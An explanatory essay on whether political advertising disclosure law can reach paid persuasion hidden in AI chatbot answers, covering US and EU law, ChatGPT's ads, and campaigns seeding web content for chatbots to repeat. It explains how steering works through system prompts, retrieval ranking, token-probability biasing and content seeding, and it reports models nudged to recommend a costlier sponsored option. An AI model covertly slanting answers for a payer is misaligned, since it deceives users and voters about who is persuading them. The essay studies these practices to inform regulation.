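# Can political and issue advertising disclosure law reach persuasion embedded in AI answers?

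## What disclosure law requires and how paid persuasion can enter an AI answer

Political advertising disclosure laws require people who pay for political messages to say so publicly. A leaflet against a tax rise, for example, names the committee behind it, and voters can usually look up who funds that committee. Legislators wrote these rules for leaflets, newspapers, radio, television and, later, web pages. In all of those media, an advertisement has a beginning and an end, and somebody bought the space for it.

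A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in one consistent voice, so if someone has paid to slant that answer, it may contain no separate advertisement to label. Whether disclosure law can still work depends on what the law requires and on which stage of producing the answer the payment influenced.

### What the laws demand, and why

Most disclosure laws have three requirements. The message must carry a notice, which American lawyers call a *disclaimer*, saying who paid for it or authorised it. Journalists and rivals must be able to search a public record of the advertisements or of the spending on them. Either the payer or the publisher must also report. A recent example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, it requires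 political ads to carry a clear label and state who paid for them and what they cost.

Disclosure law can place the duty to report on the spender or on the broadcaster. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) dealt with a rule that required a person outside any campaign to file a statement after giving or spending more than 100 dollars in a year on federal elections. The US Government Accountability Office's *Broadcast and Cable Television* (2013) describes rules that require broadcasters to disclose when someone has paid for commercial or political programming, so that the public knows "when and by whom it is being persuaded". Kielbowicz and Lawson trace this duty to a 1927 statute and recount how the early rules proved unexpectedly useful in the 1940s, during a controversy over covert political promotions. By 2013 the GAO was reporting that viewers found sponsored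 programming harder and harder to recognise, partly because of video news releases, which are publicity films made to look like news reports.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign finance law, lists in its summary of *Buckley v. Valeo* the reasons the Supreme Court accepted for requiring disclosure. Disclosure helps voters judge candidates by showing where campaign money comes from and where it goes, deters corruption by exposing large donors, and gives enforcers the information they need to catch violations of other rules, such as contribution limits. The Court also noted Congress's concern that donors would again send money through channels the main rules did not cover, and an AI answer is such a channel.

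Publishing donors' names can expose them to harassment, and the Court allowed small parties an exemption if they can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. Still, it considered disclosure the least restrictive remedy in most cases, and American law has since come to rely on it more. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, partly because disclosure was a less restrictive alternative that the internet had made more effective. Gaps in disclosure matter more each time a limit is struck down on this reasoning.

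Ballot measures need separate treatment because they involve no candidate who could be corrupted. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in referendums, holding that the corruption risk it saw in candidate elections "simply is not present in a popular vote on a public issue". The main remaining reason for disclosure is the voter's interest in knowing who is speaking. In a footnote, the Court allowed states to require advertisers to identify themselves so that people can evaluate their arguments. It also remarked that corporate advertising "is likely to be highly visible", which was a safe assumption in 1978.

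Three years later, in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 250-dollar contribution cap in Berkeley, California. An association formed to oppose a rent control ballot measure had accepted contributions above the cap. The Court reasoned that a public filing of contributors and amounts would protect the political system well enough. Berkeley already published the names of everyone who gave more than 50 dollars in local newspapers, twice in the last week of the campaign. Justices Blackmun and O'Connor agreed with the result but would not call the city's interest in disclosure "insubstantial", as the majority had. They pointed to the majority's remark that committees often take "seductive names" that hide who is behind them.

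### An invented example

Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent-control measure, and a landlords' association that opposes it pays 50,000 dollars to have a chatbot favour the "no" side when people ask what rent control does. That is a modest sum compared with the cost of a single mailing to the 71,088 registered voters of Berkeley in 1977, which campaigners there put at 12,800 dollars, or around 70,000 at today's prices.

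The case is awkward for disclosure law. The answer never mentions a candidate, so it falls outside *express advocacy*, the American term for a message that plainly urges the election or defeat of a named candidate. It is closer to *issue advertising*, meaning paid messages about a policy or public question that do not expressly ask people to vote for or against a candidate. The answer also need not tell anyone how to vote on the measure.

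An AI answer can persuade without containing a false statement. It might spend three sentences on landlords who take flats off the market and half a sentence on tenants who get to stay in their homes. Similarly, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) notes that an answer about regulation can stress either consumer protection and accountability or compliance costs and lost flexibility, and defend either version with facts. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which AI-written articles that kept to the facts and varied only in emphasis shifted readers' attitudes to policy.

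### How a chatbot builds an answer

Training is the first point at which paid persuasion can enter an AI answer. In *pretraining*, a developer trains a language model, the program at the core of the chatbot, on a very large amount of text until it predicts the next word well. In *fine-tuning*, the developer adjusts the model until it responds to requests as an assistant would. The landlords could try to influence pretraining by filling the web with their material long before the vote, but this is slow and uncertain. Fine-tuning is more reliable but requires access to the model. A developer could reward answers that dwell on housing supply. In both cases the bias is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, where nobody can read it as a sentence.

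When a person types a question, the chatbot's software adds further instructions called a *system prompt*, as Dartmouth's *Understanding How GenAI Works* explains. The *operator*, the company that runs the chatbot, controls these instructions, and the person asking normally never sees them. The operator can add an advertiser's message to them with almost no engineering. *PILA* (2026), a paper on inserting ads into AI answers, includes a template that gives the model a question, a brand name and some ad text, and instructs it to answer while "naturally incorporating the provided ad content". The template also instructs the model to put a tag around the ad, so the operator's software can detect where the ad begins and ends even if the reader can't. An instruction such as "on housing policy, lead with the effects on supply" would change the answer's emphasis without adding a separate ad to tag.

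Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, a step called *retrieval*. The software fetches pages and places their text beside the question, and the model writes from both. The answer is therefore influenced by whoever wrote those pages and by the operator, who decides how to rank the pages. Qiu and Mei describe how an operator could add an advertiser's bid to the ranking score, and point out that the answer would still read as an ordinary one. Outsiders can also influence answers without a deal with the operator. In one study Qiu and Mei cite, publishers made their pages up to about 40 per cent more visible in AI answers by such means as adding citations, quotations and statistics.

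Then the model writes. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and the software picks one. As the University of Central Florida's *How Do Generative AI Tools Like ChatGPT Work* describes, the chosen token joins the input and the calculation starts again. An operator can reach into this loop without touching either the model or its instructions. In Camargo's formulation, each token *w* gets a score *s*, and a number λ sets how strongly the scores count:

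new probability of *w* ∝ old probability of *w* × e^(λ·s)

Suppose a sentence so far reads "Rent control mainly affects", and the only candidates for the next word are "stability", with probability 0.6, and "supply", with probability 0.4. If "supply" has a score of 1, "stability" has a score of 0, and λ is 1, the 0.4 is multiplied by about 2.72. After rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one, "supply" has a probability of about 0.64. "Stability" still appears about 36% of the time.

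Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance of an outcome with the intervention minus the chance without it, which here is 24 percentage points. Someone who asks the question once and gets one answer cannot see this difference. *AdSteer* (2026) uses adjustments of this type to work sponsored content into answers without retraining the model. Camargo argues that secretly steering political or commercial answers this way is feasible, but offers no evidence that any major provider does it.

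A second model can also work an ad into an answer that the first model wrote without one, which is the method PILA uses. An operator who kept the ad-free draft would have a record of how the ad changed the answer. The other methods do not produce such a record unless someone runs the same question twice.

All this differs from selling ad space. Search engines sell fixed slots, and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) observes that a generated answer has none. The closest older practice is *native advertising*, paid content made to look like the editorial content around it. People usually prepare native ads by hand and in advance, though, so a finished copy exists before anyone reads it.

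### Five routes into the conversation

Sorting these possibilities by who pays whom gives five routes, and the landlords could use four of them.

- An *adjacent ad* is a separate, labelled ad next to or below the answer. The association buys a box reading "Vote no", and the answer stays as it was.
- In *paid steering*, a third party pays the operator to change what the answer itself says. The 50,000 dollars goes to the chatbot company, which adjusts its instructions, its page ranking, its training or its word probabilities.
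- *Source seeding* means publishing or paying for web content so that chatbots will retrieve and repeat it. The money goes to a web-content firm that puts out articles on the harms of rent control. The operator receives nothing and may never find out.
- In *owner steering*, the operator tilts answers towards its own views or interests and no outsider pays. The chatbot company's owner might hold rental property, or just dislike rent control. The landlords get their answer free.
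- A *campaign chatbot* is one that a political campaign runs, or has someone run for it, to persuade the people who talk to it. The association's money pays for a "Rent Facts" assistant on the "no" campaign's website.

Documented commercial practice is almost entirely limited to the mildest of these. Several large AI services sell ads next to their answers. Qiu and Mei surveyed public documentation as of May 2026 and found that the major systems kept ads visibly separate from answers. They knew of none that disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored material inside the text. They also found no standard way to price a slant. Advertisers usually pay per view or per click, and a slant can't be counted that way. Qiu and Mei identify industry associations as the natural buyers, because they gain when a whole category looks good and don't need to be mentioned by name. A landlords' association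 fits this description.

Qiu and Mei propose a different remedy for each source of influence: disclosure where an advertiser pays the platform, antitrust enforcement where a platform favours its own products, and better platform security where outsiders manipulate the system. These remedies suit shopping better than politics, because antitrust law can do little about a platform owner who slants answers against rent control but sells no housing. In the landlords' case, source seeding involves a payer, a paid publisher and an invoice, all of which disclosure law has long dealt with, though the operator may see it as a security problem.

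The renter who asks the question may get much the same answer whether the money went to the operator, the content firm or the campaign, but the legal duties could be very different in each case.

### Four questions for any disclosure law

1. **What triggers the duty?** It might be a payment, the mention of a candidate, a date close to an election, or the existence of something the statute calls an advertisement. The landlords' answer has a payment behind it and no candidate in it, and whether it counts as an advertisement is open to argument. Owner steering lacks even the payment.
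2. **Who must disclose?** The association knows about the money on every route it pays for. The operator knows only if it was party to the deal, yet it alone controls what appears on the screen. If the duty falls on the association alone, a report may reach a public file while the renter sees nothing.
3. **What does the notice say?** A line naming the landlords' association would tell the renter what the *Bellotti* footnote had in mind. A line saying that an AI wrote the text, which is an *identity disclosure*, would be true of every answer the chatbot gives, paid or unpaid.
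4. **Who can check?** An archive of television spots works because everyone saw the same spot. A chatbot's wording normally varies a little each time, even for an identical question, and the operator may hold the only copy of what it told a particular renter. A regulator or researcher who suspects a tilt has to ask the question many times over and have something to compare the answers with, or else get access to the operator's instructions, ranking rules and contracts.

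## Ads beside ChatGPT's answers and the EU's Digital Services Act

The most open way for the landlords' association to spend its 50,000 dollars is to buy an adjacent ad. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now sells these in more than forty countries, according to its *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*. It would reject this one because its rules forbid political ads. If OpenAI changed those rules, the ad would fit a definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, and could go in the public archive the law provides for. Paid steering is a much harder case under the same law.

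### How the ads work

OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that two days earlier Google had insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Senator Edward Markey pointed out in a letter about chatbot advertising that OpenAI had denied testing ads only a few weeks before.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads, and ads aren't shown to accounts that OpenAI believes belong to under-18s. Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages.

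ChatGPT shows one ad at a time below the answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers". It says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that the model can't access the ad on the screen unless the user shares it. That detail is more useful than the promise, because a model that never receives the ad's text can't repeat it. But it doesn't rule out changes to the model's training or instructions, which is where paid steering would happen.

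OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes the auction for this space as relevance-weighted and second-price. Advertisers set a maximum bid per click or per thousand views, and OpenAI weighs each bid by how well the ad suits the conversation. In the textbook version of such an auction, an ad with a 5-dollar bid and a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.5, while an ad with a 3-dollar bid and a relevance of 1 scores 3. The second ad wins and pays 2.50 dollars, the minimum it needed to stay ahead. OpenAI's own formula may differ.

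Advertisers can add "context hints" describing the conversations they want their ads to appear beside, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee a match, and Search Engine Land reports that advertisers never learn which conversations triggered their ads. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of 3 to 5 dollars a click. At 5 dollars, the association's money would buy at least 10,000 visits to a "Vote no" page, or one for every seven of Berkeley's registered voters in 1977, but it wouldn't change the wording of ChatGPT's answer.

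Ads in ChatGPT have spread quickly from the United States, first to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and then by 11 August to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A week later, OpenAI announced ads in 31 European countries at once in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Its *Ads Manager Availability* page lists 52 countries where advertisers can sign up and buy ads without a salesperson. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI launched without personalised ads, so it chooses ads there based on the current conversation and not on earlier ones.

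### The ban on political ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, disallow ads that argue for or against political actors, elections, public policy or contested social issues. The examples include support for or opposition to a candidate, a party or a referendum, encouragement to vote or not to vote, and advocacy on taxes, climate policy or immigration enforcement. This covers far more than express advocacy in American law. The policy rules out an ad reading "Vote no". It also rules out one headed "What rent control does to housing supply" that never mentions the vote, provided that OpenAI's reviewers recognise it as advocacy.

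Government bodies can't advertise at all, even with public service announcements. The city could not buy an ad telling people when the polls open.

Under a separate rule, OpenAI keeps ads of any kind out of conversations that involve political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilisation on elections, candidates or public policy, and out of conversations focused on contentious social issues. Ads can still appear in a conversation that mentions politics only in passing, but a political conversation isn't automatically exempt from the rule because it is framed as educational.

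On its help page, OpenAI makes a broader promise that ads are not eligible to appear near politics. If a renter asks what rent control does, that promise should keep a moving company's ad from appearing below the answer. Under the November rules the ad might well appear, because the question is about public policy but contains no advocacy.

OpenAI reviews ads in three stages, checking first that the advertiser is a legitimate business, then the ad's text, images and landing page, and finally each conversation in which the ad might appear. Machine-learning systems, including language models, do most of the reviewing and pass risky or doubtful cases to people. Users can report an ad, and OpenAI may pause it while it investigates. Advertisers must also give accurate information about their ownership and affiliations. Under that rule, OpenAI would catch a landlords' front group with one of the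 "seductive names" that worried the justices in the Berkeley case only if somebody at the company looked into who funded it.

### What auditors have found

Outside researchers have tested the promise to keep ads separate from answers, and so far it holds up. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing users of different incomes and races, and ran 335 prompts through them in more than 127,000 conversations. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were mostly for consumer goods and were clearly separated from the text of the answers.

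The same researchers found that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra 1,000 dollars of median household income. At that rate, an account representing a neighbourhood with a median income 50,000 dollars higher would have a little over a third of the poorer account's odds. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern and don't treat it as proof that OpenAI targets poorer people. Still, if OpenAI accepted issue advertising about housing, low-income renters would probably see more of it than homeowners in wealthier districts.

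Visibly separating an ad from an answer doesn't prove that the answer is independent of the advertiser. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking, a firm that sells search-marketing tools, studied 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Search Engine Land reports that answers cited 3.63% of the companies whose ads ran beneath them, and that 4.44% of answers mentioned the advertiser's brand. So advertising doesn't seem to get a company into the answer. A stronger test would compare answers to the same prompts before and after a company started to advertise.

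SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads on 28.76% of ChatGPT prompts in the "News & Politics" category. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its political rule, because the study used commercial prompts, and a prompt about buying a newspaper subscription could fall into that category without mentioning politics.

More worryingly, 14.35% of ads appeared beside the wrong topic. OpenAI may filter out political conversations more carefully than it matches ads to subjects, but if it gets the subject wrong one time in seven, it will probably let some ads into political conversations. Ads are still fairly rare in ordinary use. Rijo (2026), in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*, reports that they appeared on 4.47% of American queries.

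### Other chatbots, and what nobody has documented

ChatGPT's ad format is typical of large AI services that show ads. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* arranges possible formats on a spectrum from "obvious" to "hidden" and puts OpenAI's approach at the obvious end. Qiu and Mei surveyed official documents up to May 2026 and found that other large services were also at the obvious end or had no ads.

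| Service | Paid material | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some countries, within the overview | Ads come from existing Google search and shopping campaigns |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the chat |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats | Chats may shape the ads people see elsewhere on Meta's services |
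| Perplexity | None in its product cards | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, no advertiser influence on answers, no unsolicited product placement |
| Grok | No official documents found | None found |

Google started showing ads with AI answers before OpenAI did. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), it brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by that December. SE Ranking found ads on 6.8% of News & Politics prompts in AI Mode, Google's conversational search product. Google therefore doesn't keep ads away from that whole category, but the finding doesn't show whether it would accept a political ad there. In the EU, Google no longer carries political ads at all.

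Copilot's "ad voice" puts a line of explanation between the answer and the ad. In a political ad, that line ("since you were asking about rents...") would already be a small piece of persuasion fitted to the conversation, even with a label on it.

Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented auction for paid content inside answers, but this is weak evidence that no such content is sold. An operator and an association could arrange it by private contract, without an auction, and neither would have much reason to publish the contract. The survey leaves out Grok only because Qiu and Mei found no official documents about paid ads in it. The survey is also half a year old, and OpenAI expanded its ads from one country to more than forty in well under a year.

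*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that without access to training data or fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether a company has tweaked its answers to favour a product.

There is also no technical obstacle to embedding sponsored persuasion in AI answers. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment in which Wu and colleagues nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The newer paper shows that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens, defeats the sponsored recommendation in twelve models. That presumably works because a table puts the prices side by side. A renter who asked for a table on rent control would get no similar column to expose a slant in the answer.

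Some paid content already reaches the models through outside tools. Chatbots and AI agents increasingly call these tools, many of them through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some return ads with their results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. When they called the tools, 226 servers returned 6,499 ads. Of these, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, 30% named the advertiser, and 42.2% disclosed nothing.

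Here the people who run the tools insert most of the ads and collect the commission, so the chatbot's operator receives no money. The model gets the ad as ordinary text and may repeat it with or without its label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard tag to each paid item, so that the user's software can display the sponsor's name regardless of what the model writes. That would work for a paid listing in a tool's results, but not for a slant, because a slant isn't a separate item that can be tagged.

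### A labelled ad under the Digital Services Act

The DSA defines an advertisement as information designed to promote someone's message, commercial or not, which an online platform presents on its interface in return for payment specifically for promoting that information. The landlords' "Vote no" box would fit this definition because it would promote their association's message, and the association would pay OpenAI specifically to promote it. The definition doesn't require a commercial purpose, a candidate or an election date.

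Article 26 requires that anyone shown an ad be able to tell that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that was someone else, and why it was shown to them in particular. ChatGPT's ads already come close to meeting this requirement. Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), a marketing firm's description of the first American ads, shows a "Sponsored by" line and an "About this ad" option that reveals who paid and why the user is seeing the ad.

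Article 39 also requires the largest services, but not smaller ones, to keep a public, searchable archive of their ads. Each entry must show the ad, its sponsor and payer, the dates it ran, any targeting and the number of people reached, and must stay available for a year after the ad last ran. A journalist covering the rent-control vote could look up the landlords' ad there without having been shown it.

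That duty will soon apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. It has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, after which breaches could cost it up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). As of early December 2026, the designation stands, but OpenAI does not yet have to provide an archive.

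ChatGPT is now classed as a search engine, but the DSA's definition of an advertisement and its labelling duty both refer to online platforms, which are services that store and publish what their users post. OpenAI could therefore argue that neither applies to it. However, Article 39 explicitly requires search engines to archive their advertisements, which would make little sense if the definition excluded ads on search engines. This is a strong argument that the definition covers search engines, but a weaker one that the labelling duty does, because Article 26 imposes that duty only on platforms. OpenAI labels its ads voluntarily, so nobody has much reason to contest the question.

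It is also unclear which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million are users of its search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe a "hybrid service" whose functions the decision does not seem to separate. They expect OpenAI to publish an ad archive and to cover its advertising system in its risk assessment. The archive would presumably include ads below answers that used no search, but that depends on how the Commission supervises the service.

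### Paid steering under the same definition

Suppose instead that the association pays an operator to lead with housing supply whenever someone in the city asks about rent control. There is a good argument that the resulting answer is an advertisement. It is information that the operator presents on its interface, and the association has paid for it to promote its side. The definition doesn't require a box, a border or fixed text. The operator could hardly claim not to know which answers it sold, because it wrote the instruction. Vermeulen and Lemoine see ChatGPT's designation as confirming that the DSA can cover kinds of service that didn't exist when legislators drafted it. Reading the definition to exclude such answers would also let an operator escape the rules by hiding the ad better.

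However, the DSA's definition of an advertisement requires that the payment promote specific information. An inserted passage of ad copy easily meets that requirement, but a change of emphasis may not. In the word-probability example, payment raised the chance of "supply" from 40% to 64%. Out of every 100 answers, 64 would use the word, and 40 of those would have used it anyway. Nobody can tell which 24 answers the payment changed, so the operator would have to label every answer on the subject, including the 36 that used "stability", or label none.

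The association has also supplied only a preference about what comes first, not a message in the usual sense, and the model writes the sentences. An operator could disguise the payment as part of a broad partnership or data licence, and it would then not obviously be money "specifically" for promoting anything.

The stronger argument is that the definition of advertising covers answers when a payment is tied to an instruction, because the definition depends on what the money was for. Articles 26 and 39 are harder to apply because both assume an ad that someone can identify and store. An operator could add a line to every answer about rent control naming the association as a paying sponsor, and archive the instruction, the payer and the number of conversations affected. But neither article describes this approach, and it would probably take a ruling to establish that it was enough.

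Two of the other routes fall outside the advertising rules more clearly. Owner steering involves no payment, and in source seeding the payment goes to a publisher, so the chatbot presents the material for free. Creators' paid posts on social media fall outside the rules for the same reason. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, counted these posts separately from the platform's formal ads, whether or not the creators disclosed the payment.

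For those cases the DSA offers a less precise tool. From January OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to electoral processes. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that this lets regulators examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. The designation also gives approved outside researchers a right to request data. These rules apply whether or not an answer counts as an ad, so they could reach an operator's own bias. Grok, whose ad arrangements nobody has documented, already faces an investigation under the DSA. But a risk assessment covers a whole service, so a renter wouldn't learn from it that landlords had paid for the paragraph on the screen.

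### A ban that OpenAI can lift

The DSA would require the landlords' box to be labeled and archived, but would not keep it off ChatGPT. Only OpenAI's policy does that, and OpenAI can change its policy at any time. The November text says political ads are "currently disallowed" and that the list of categories may change. The rules changed four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), and OpenAI now accepts some health and finance ads from approved advertisers.

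OpenAI has reasons to avoid political ads. Its placement rules are meant to protect users' trust and keep ads away from content that advertisers don't want beside them, and a fight over a referendum ad would help with neither. But OpenAI also has a financial incentive to accept political ads. *Just Ask for a Table* puts the ChatGPT pilot at roughly 100 million dollars of annualised revenue within six weeks, without ads in any category as contentious as elections.

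OpenAI's ban also has a drawback, because an ad beside the answer is the only route that would show the renter the association's name and, in the EU from January, put it in a public archive. The association still has its 50,000 dollars and could spend it on a web-content firm instead.

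## Campaigns and governments that pay for content chatbots will repeat

If the landlords' association turns to source seeding, it pays a publisher rather than OpenAI, so OpenAI's ban on political ads does not apply. During the 2026 midterm elections, American consultants sold this service to candidates as *generative engine optimisation* or *answer engine optimisation*, names modelled on search engine optimisation, the older trade of raising websites in Google's rankings. The Israeli government has bought it too, and disclosures required by a 1938 law on foreign agents have made much of that deal public.

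### What consultants sold in the midterms

The most detailed offer made public is a slide presentation that Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican who challenged Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts. Reuters saw the slides, and The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters account as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily pick up, along with YouTube videos and posts on Reddit, which it described as "disproportionately weighted in retrieval". It would also buy placements on reputable websites that chatbots already cite. Then it would track how the main chatbots answered political questions and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

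Under Visigent's plan, the firm could read the chatbot's answer, rewrite the pages and ask again, whereas a campaign that mails leaflets has to guess whether they worked.

Visigent's fees start at 5,000 dollars a month and reach 50,000 when they include paid media, placements or influencers, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026). The landlords' money would buy ten months of the basic service or one month of the full one. The slides also list a possible 200,000-dollar success fee for a "category win", and use the term "AI recommendation share" for how often a candidate appears in chatbots' replies. Qiu and Mei found no standard way to price a slanted answer, and Visigent's fee schedule looks like an early attempt at one.

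Reuters did not establish that Minogue's campaign adopted the plan, and the campaign did not reply to its questions. Visigent's chief executive, Thomas Howell, said the firm has six political campaigns as clients but would not name them. The slides are good evidence of what is for sale, but not of what Massachusetts voters read.

Candidates with less money can use CampSight. The Run for Something Action Fund, a progressive group that recruits young candidates, launched the tool in June. According to the group's *CampSight* page, the tool asks the major chatbots voters' questions every day, compares the answers with the candidate's website and recommends what to publish.

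The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how this worked for Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had little information about him. CampSight found that his website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, were weak, and it suggested starting threads on Reddit. Lloyd published a page of questions and answers about himself. A chatbot that had earlier recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses now favoured Lloyd.

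Lloyd's reversal could be partly chance, since it compares one chatbot's answer before and after a change, and such answers vary anyway. EconoTimes reports a September study by the Center for Campaign Innovation, which examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for Congress. When the researchers asked the same chatbot the same question again, its answers matched in favourability towards the candidate only 66% of the time.

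Consultants' clients have another reason for doubt in the same study. Campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers, but those answers were no more favourable to the candidate than the rest. They could still pick up the campaign's framing, however. Regional newspapers and broadcasters supplied about 30% of all citations, twice the share of campaign sites, which may be why Visigent wanted to buy space on other people's websites. Candidates for Congress also get a lot of press coverage, which dilutes anything they publish themselves. Candidates for state legislatures get little, so one new page can matter far more. A city's vote on rent control is probably more like Lloyd's race than a Senate campaign.

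Seeding can also be fast. Caucus AI, a research company whose founders include Kamala Harris's former chief analytics officer, Meg Schwenzfeier, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer. It concluded that candidates can insert information "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching". Wikipedia is a favourable case because chatbots rely on it heavily. Its volunteer editors may also delete a partisan addition within the hour. Still, the landlords could reach voters this way on the morning of the vote, after any pre-election donor report had come out.

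Estimates of the audience differ widely. Caucus AI puts it at 16 million voters or more, including people who read AI answers on search pages. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, which would be around 60 million people. In a late-September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, 21% had turned to AI for information on a candidate or ballot issue, or intended to, and 10% gave the same answer about choosing whom to vote for.

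### From the landlords' bank account to the renter's screen

If the association hires a firm like Visigent, the first payment goes from the association to the firm. If American election rules cover that payment, it may appear in a public spending report, most likely as the firm's name and a vague purpose such as "digital consulting". A reporter could find that entry, but the renter would have no reason to look for it.

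Next, the firm either publishes articles on its own site or pays an established site, perhaps a regional news outlet, to run one. A notice fits most naturally at this step, because the page can name the landlords and the outlet can mark the article as sponsored. Anyone who opens the page would then see who paid, as with a labelled advertorial in a newspaper.

When a chatbot retrieves the page, the sponsorship notice usually gets lost. Retrieval software often splits a page into passages and gives the model only those that match the question, and a notice at the foot of the page is unlikely to match a question about rents. Even if the model receives the notice, it may leave out the sponsor's name because the name doesn't help explain rent control. No one pays the chatbot's operator at this step, so the operator has no sale to disclose.

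Finally, the renter reads an answer that blends the landlords' article with several others in the chatbot's own words. The answer may include links, but the Center for Campaign Innovation's figures work out to more than six citations per answer, so a renter who wanted to know about sponsors would have to open half a dozen pages and read each to the end. If the model learned the article's content during training, there may be no link.

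The association can report its spending, the outlet can label its page, and the operator can truthfully state that nobody paid it, but the renter still doesn't find out about the landlords' involvement.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The best-documented case of paying for content to influence chatbot answers concerns foreign policy. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered his company Clock Tower X with the US Justice Department as an agent working for Israel. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported the terms from the filing. For 6 million dollars, Clock Tower X would run a national campaign against antisemitism, aim at least 80% of its content at young audiences and set up "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Responsible Statecraft, a magazine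 of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US interventions abroad, published the terms first.

The contract has since grown. Clock Tower X (2026) filed a payment schedule with the Justice Department in June 2026 that lists $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. The payments come through Havas, an advertising group that Israel hired for the campaign. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. The $15 million difference is about what Clock Tower X had already received by May, when The Intercept published *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026).

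The June schedule describes every instalment of the 46.5 million as "Digital Advertising", with no breakdown, so the total should not be read as the price of influencing chatbots. The Intercept traced about 6 million dollars to SparkFire, a company whose own campaign chatbot texts with Americans and sends them links to Parscale's websites. Almost 5 million went to another firm for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising.

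By March 2026 Clock Tower X was running at least 11 websites with different names and apparent purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Allyvia argues that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Drop Site News found that most of the sites averaged only a few hundred visitors a month and concluded that their main audience was software.

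It is much less clear whether they have changed many answers. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites. In July, Drop Site News asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), Perplexity answered yes and its top source was Allyvia.

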